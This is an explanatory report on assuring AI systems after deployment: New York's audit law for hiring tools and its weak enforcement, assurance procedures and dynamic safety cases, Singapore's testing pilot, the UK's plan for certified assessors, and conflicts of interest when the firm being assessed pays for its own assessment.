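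The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio or require the employer to act on a low one. It also does not require a test of whether the tool identifies good employees.

The city lets employers share an audit based on several employers' data, on certain conditions. This saves money but can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 40 men at each employer, but 38 women at nine of them and 20 at the tenth. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is about 0.91 across all ten employers, but 0.50 at the tenth. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on such an audit without contributing any data.

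For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Compliance rates can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The law applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The 18 audit reports would mean that 18% of covered employers had published an audit if 100 employers used a covered tool, but 90% if only 20 did. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report can mean either that an employer has broken the law or that the law doesn't apply to it.

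The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, examined the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

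The auditors' 17 instances were potential breaches, and one company can account for several, but the difference between one and 17 is too large to dismiss. That difference also shows that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that a tool was involved, and those who could might not have got through to the department.

### The dispute over paperwork

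Businesses object to monitoring duties mainly because they have to spend money before anyone has agreed on how to monitor. NIST's finding that methods are immature supports this objection, as does the delay in European standards. A supplier facing a fine will probably prefer a measure that is easy to document to one that might reveal a fault. For example, the hospital whose staff checked every week that scores appeared would have had two years of perfect records, although that check could not show whether the scores were accurate.

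*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the same tendency in human oversight. Teams show an organisation chart and assume it is enough. According to the article, they should instead provide the reviewer's name and authority, the event that triggers a review, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is still paperwork, but an outsider could use it to find out whether anyone had ever intervened.

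The opposing argument is that without a legal duty to monitor, nobody will pay to develop monitoring methods. A duty creates customers for monitoring tools, which would address the lack of incentive raised at NIST's workshops, and gives suppliers and hospitals a reason to exchange data. Banking offers a useful precedent, since banks had to monitor purchased models under guidance that set out principles and let them choose the statistics. However, banks also had strong financial reasons to predict defaults well, and examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the guidance changed.

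Europe's experience doesn't fully support either argument. The standards were not ready in time for the August 2026 deadline, so a legal duty evidently does not guarantee that methods will be ready. But postponing the deadline also removes some of the pressure to finish the standards. The European Union defends making the template voluntary instead of binding by saying that suppliers need flexibility to design monitoring for their own organisations. This is reasonable for products as different as a hiring tool and a heart monitor. However, regulators may receive plans they can't compare, and a small supplier may have trouble working out what is enough.

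New York's law suggests that missing methods are not the only cause of weak compliance. It requires a simple calculation that an auditor can do in a spreadsheet, yet researchers found few reports and the city missed most of the potential breaches. Uncertain scope and weak enforcement explain this better than technical difficulty does, since even a perfect monitoring template would not have helped an applicant whose call went to the wrong office.

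Duties for which methods already exist are a sensible place to begin. A supplier can record every version of a system and tell its customers when the system changes. A deployer can keep a fixed test set, count the errors it can observe and report the totals. These tasks take staff time, so a small hospital might need to share the work or score fewer cases. But they produce numbers that a regulator can check against the original claim. Nobody yet knows how to measure some other effects well, such as gradual changes in how nurses use their judgement. For these, a duty to investigate and publish the method would be more useful than a duty to report a score.

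## Trials of assurance that continues through a system's life

Anyone with a legal duty to monitor an AI system still needs a working method, and one that looks sensible on paper may fail when records are missing and staff have changed jobs. Kim and colleagues designed a procedure that outside assessors could use from a system's conception through to its monitoring, then tried it on two real systems.

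### A procedure for outside assessors

Kim and colleagues set five requirements, each in response to a weakness they saw in existing methods. An assurance process should:

1. examine both how people built the system and what their work produced
2. cover every stage and everyone involved, including users and affected people
3. give assessors clear instructions
4. lead to concrete recommendations
5. come with evidence that it is usable and effective

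The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, a grid that shows how much each of six groups, from leaders to affected communities, took part in each stage. The assessor then follows an interview protocol with questions for each group, asking leaders what would make them shut the system down and deployers how they know when to go back to an earlier model. A hospital could usefully answer both questions before buying an AI tool.

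The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and scores the system on a maturity matrix with 41 topics. Each topic gets a process score based on the interviews and an outcomes score based on the collected material. The table summarises the criteria for monitoring.

| Score | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, lagging | The team has not thought about monitoring | No monitoring system exists |
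| 2, basic | The plan omits something critical, such as whether data will keep arriving | A system exists but has gaps, such as no plan for who updates the model |
| 3, intermediate | The plan covers data, outputs, users' behaviour and wider effects | The system tracks data and outputs, and staff have assigned roles |
| 4, industry-leading | The plan adds regular interviews with users and affected people | Staff regularly use tools that send alerts, and they hold those interviews |

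These criteria don't measure how large a decline must be for the monitoring to detect it. A hospital that tracked late blood results and the daily number of alerts might score 3 for outcomes without comparing any alert with what happened to the patient.

The report template converts the scores into a rating from 1 to 4 for each stage and for the whole system, and includes recommended steps towards the next level of the matrix. The weakest part determines the overall rating, so a single "lagging" score limits the system to a 2. A rating of 1 means the assessor had too little access to judge. This stops a firm from earning a good rating by withholding its worst records, but the hospital's purchased tool could also get a 1 if the supplier refused to describe its training data, however carefully the hospital monitored the tool.

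### What the trials found, and when

Two members of the research team applied the procedure themselves. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a tool that tagged business documents, and seven at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance. Each organisation had more than 1,000 employees. The firm had already abandoned its tool, and the agency was still testing its own.

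The document tool's main faults began in the first stage, the value proposition. A leader on the project said the business had been eager to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not properly consulted the employees who would use it, and its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Those employees responded badly to the tool during testing, and the firm never deployed it.

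A future user at the housing agency wanted to know how the model would affect people who needed housing, but the user had no way to find out. This problem came up during testing, but it would matter more once the model was in use. Three successive teams had worked on the model, and interviewees had trouble answering questions about work done long before. The document project had also lost knowledge when people left.

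Kim and colleagues conclude that organisations with little money for assurance may gain most from doing it early, when problems are cheaper to fix and people still remember their decisions. This is plausible, but these two trials could hardly have supported any other conclusion. Neither tool was in regular use, so the trials could not have found faults that develop after months of use. The benefit of an early check at the firm is also hypothetical, because managers determined to use AI might have ignored the assessor.

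The trials left much of the procedure untested. The researchers did not collect data, performance results or documents from either project, so they could not test the outcome half of the matrix. They interviewed no affected people and did not check whether anyone acted on their recommendations. They also used the interviews at the firm to help design the matrix before applying it to the same project, so it is not surprising that the matrix fitted.

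Six outside experts in assurance, auditing or governance gave their opinions of the procedure after a presentation of about ten minutes. Most found it comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily, although one thought it too general. Three wanted changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as a role for the people who integrate it. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, saying that internal teams know the business and the system better.

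This is useful feedback on a design, but it doesn't show that the procedure makes AI systems better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say a true test would be a randomised study over several years, comparing the results of carrying out the recommendations with those of other approaches. A university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI testing, partly funded their work.

### An assurance case that reopens when an indicator fails

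Kim and colleagues' report describes a system on a particular date. Assessors can return later, but the report doesn't change when the system does. An assurance case can stay current if each of its claims depends on a measurement that somebody keeps making.

The best-known type is the safety case, which concerns whether a system is safe enough for a particular setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), organisations often use them to decide whether to build, buy or deploy a system. In some industries, they write the case before development begins and revise it throughout the system's life.

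Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed reusable patterns for such arguments. One pattern supports the claim that a system is still acceptably safe after an update. The organisation must show that:

- it followed a formal procedure for making the change
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests
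- live indicators remain within limits fixed in advance
- somebody approved the revised case and recorded the decision

Live indicators draw on earlier work on "dynamic safety cases" by Cârlan and colleagues, who proposed partly automating the revision of a safety case as the system changes. The table applies live indicators to the hospital's deterioration tool, using invented figures.

| Part of the case | Content |
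|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 catches at least 70% of deteriorations on this hospital's wards, at the current alert threshold |
| Evidence before use | In a silent trial, version 4 caught 160 of 200 deteriorations (80%) |
| Live indicator | The share caught among the latest 100 deteriorations, corrected for the effects of treatment |
| Trigger | The share falls below 70%, or the supplier changes the version, or the hospital changes the threshold |
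| Consequence | The claim is open again, and nurses stop treating silence as reassurance until reviewers accept new evidence |

A breach gives the hospital good reason to act, though it does not prove the claim false. The chance that the tool catches fewer than 70 of a given 100 deteriorations is below 1% if its true rate is still 80%, and about 83% if that rate is only 65%. However, the hospital may have to wait for a breach. On a ward with 20 deteriorations a month, a sudden fall from 80% to 60% would take about two and a half months to bring the rolling figure down to 70%. One of the control charts described earlier would usually react sooner, and the hospital could use it as the indicator instead.

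A dashboard could show the same figure, but the assurance case also records which decisions depend on it. For example, the hospital might have reduced routine observations at night because the tool was catching most deteriorations. If the case records this, a breach also triggers a review of that decision, even if the manager who made it has left.

The test for updates in Lee and colleagues' pattern needs to be stricter, because an organisation can pass a test for "no significant degradation" simply by testing very few cases. Suppose the old version gets 45 of 50 cases right and the new one gets 40 of a different 50. The new version has made twice as many mistakes, but chance could easily explain the difference, so it passes. It would be better to make the supplier show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. These results can't rule out a decline of more than 20 percentage points,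 so the update would fail until the supplier tested more cases.

Lee and colleagues use such a margin in their one case study, which applies a different pattern to a pilot system for scoring government tenders. A language model replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 2.8% between the AI and a human, compared with 3.0% between two humans. The limit was 5%, but the paper compares it with −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. If the limit applies to the difference between the two pairings, inconsistency between the AI and a human could have reached 8% and still passed, which is too lenient to show that the AI is "no worse". Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they chose the right supplier.

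The case study made a single comparison, using artificial tenders, so it doesn't show whether staff would keep an assurance case up to date for years, especially for a purchased system that the supplier may change without notice.

### Singapore's pilot and the tests since

Singapore has organised many more trials, but they cover a narrower task. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began matching organisations that had generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model.

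The report calls all 17 organisations deployers, but five intended their applications for business clients, which makes them closer to suppliers. An outsider's test could benefit those clients, but it would not necessarily reflect the clients' own data or staff.

At least 15 of the 17 organisations treated inaccurate or incomplete output as a priority. Changi General Hospital, for example, had a tool that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. Its tester, Softserve, compared the final summary with an expert's version. It also checked the facts the model had extracted, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what they implied. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows which step to repair. Simple code can do both extra checks, so they would be easy to repeat.

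Most testers used a language model to judge outputs, and most also used human reviewers. Test data caused the most trouble, with difficulties reported for 13 of the applications. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, while two used tens of thousands or more. In many projects, the deployer and tester together worked 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

Sixteen of the applications were already live, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users, but the pilot does not appear to have monitored them over time. The report states that live production data was "not an option during the pilot", and it describes no second round of tests after an update or a period of use. The organisers also did not ask to see the results, so the report describes how the testers worked but not how many applications did badly or whether any improved.

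The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists a maximum of three months for each testing project. By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group included a clinical guidance chatbot, a legal research tool and an accounting application with AI agents. There were 13 new case studies, so the total of 30 appears to include the original 17.

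One of the new case studies may be a second test of the same product. AIDX tested Fourtitude's customer-service chatbot in the pilot, and the new case study pairs Fourtitude's multilingual support chatbot with a different tester, Dynamo AI. Even if the two chatbots are the same product, the results would be comparable only if both firms used similar tests.

The programme's rules do little to encourage retesting. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires each project to teach the organisers something new, such as how to test a type of application or risk that the pilot did not cover. Repeating last year's test on an updated chatbot might not qualify, although it would probably benefit the chatbot's users. Official guidance also concentrates on testing before release. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* sets out tests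 for whether an application is safe and reliable enough to go live.

The time required is another obstacle. At 75 hours a test, repeating the whole exercise after every fortnightly update would take 1,950 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Repeats should take much less time, however, because participants spent much of the pilot deciding what to test and how. A contributor from PwC suggests in the pilot report that the language models used as judges could later monitor the application and send alerts. Deployers would then get more use from the original work, as long as people kept checking the judges for mistakes.

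Other work on assurance after deployment is also at an early stage. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* (2026) describes a framework intended for ongoing assessment instead of one-time certification. The framework's case studies, some connected with the Singapore pilot, reportedly led to clearer deployment decisions and identified what needed improvement before use. Reports on accountability after deployment were still to come. Resaro sells AI testing, so this evidence also comes from a firm with an interest in the result.

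### The UK's plan for assessors

Singapore's trials depended on finding competent testers. The UK government's roadmap of September 2025 sets out how Britain could get more of them. It counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people, but describes the quality of their services as unclear. Some organisations certify competence in AI assurance, but UKAS, the national accreditation body, has accredited none of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

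The government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to begin with individuals because standards for processes and firms are still too few or too new, and because a certified process might be hard to change as better methods appeared. This is reasonable, but a qualified assessor using a poor method can do a poor job, so standards will still be needed.

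Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors need to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector in which a system operates, and to judge the system's wider effects on society. Technical assessors also need to know complex AI systems in detail. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. Firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep qualified people.

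An assessor may need to know the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm and its parameters, and may need records of how the organisation monitors, updates and repairs it. Some assurance services require access to the model's inner workings, while others need only documents. Firms may refuse to provide this information because they want to protect trade secrets, fear weakening their security or have never kept proper records. One remedy is a secure environment in which an assessor can run tests without taking away a copy of the model or the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined.

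The government also wants guidelines on what information firms should expect to give an assessor they hire. These would help a company that built its own model. But if a hospital hires an assessor for a purchased tool, much of the information belongs to the supplier, which may have no agreement with the assessor. The hospital would still need a contract that obliges the supplier to cooperate.

To carry out these plans, the government said it would bring together a consortium of professional and standards bodies. In its first year, the consortium was to develop a voluntary code of ethics, help define the necessary skills and list the information that different services require. Certification or registration would come later, but no date was set. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. That money is meant to address the risks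 of highly capable AI, so work on a conventional score for hospital patients is unlikely to be a priority.

### When the firm being assessed pays

Even a skilled assessor with full access has a reason to please a client who might hire them again. In Singapore's programme, testers may charge, and the organisers expect some to use a free first test to win paid work. The tester and the client keep the results confidential unless they choose to share them. Confidentiality makes it easier to recruit participants, since a bad result need not embarrass anyone, but it gives buyers little reason to rely on the good results that firms publish.

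The problem can arise even when every tester is honest. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time and its supplier needs a test result of at least 90%. On a test of 100 questions, the chatbot will score that high by luck about one time in ten. If the supplier commissions five such tests from different firms and publishes only the best result, there is about a 41% chance that the published result is a pass. A buyer who sees one favourable report can't tell how many other tests the supplier commissioned.

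Assessors can also become less independent as they and their clients get to know each other. Two of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted an ongoing partnership, so that assessors could help an organisation improve. Assessors would then understand the system better, but after a year they would partly be judging the results of their own advice. An organisation could reduce this conflict by having one firm advise and another assess, though it would then pay two firms to learn the same system.

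Accreditation addresses some of these problems. In May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from EDB, the country's economic development agency, says the scheme will help companies find weaknesses before deployment. The AI Verify Foundation has since accredited the first firms. Its press release, *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, lists technical competence, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing among the requirements. A financially secure tester can more easily afford to lose a client, but none of these requirements determines who chooses and pays the tester. An executive at Asenion, a testing firm interested in the scheme, nevertheless said that accreditation would let firms prove their independence.

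Changing who pays would address the conflict more directly. Under the procurement template described earlier, the buyer pays the auditor. Singapore planned to subsidise some testing, but the money would go to the company that built or deployed the application, which would lower the cost of a test without changing who selects the tester. A public body could instead assign testers, or a group of buyers could hire one together.

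Publishing assurance reports would help even if the supplier kept paying for the assurance. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regular disclosure of these reports would press organisations to improve. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check safety cases, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that oversight bodies can trace changes. A registry of approved cases would leave out the failures, so a supplier could fail four tests and disclose only the one it passed. To prevent this, testers would have to register each test before it began and report every result.
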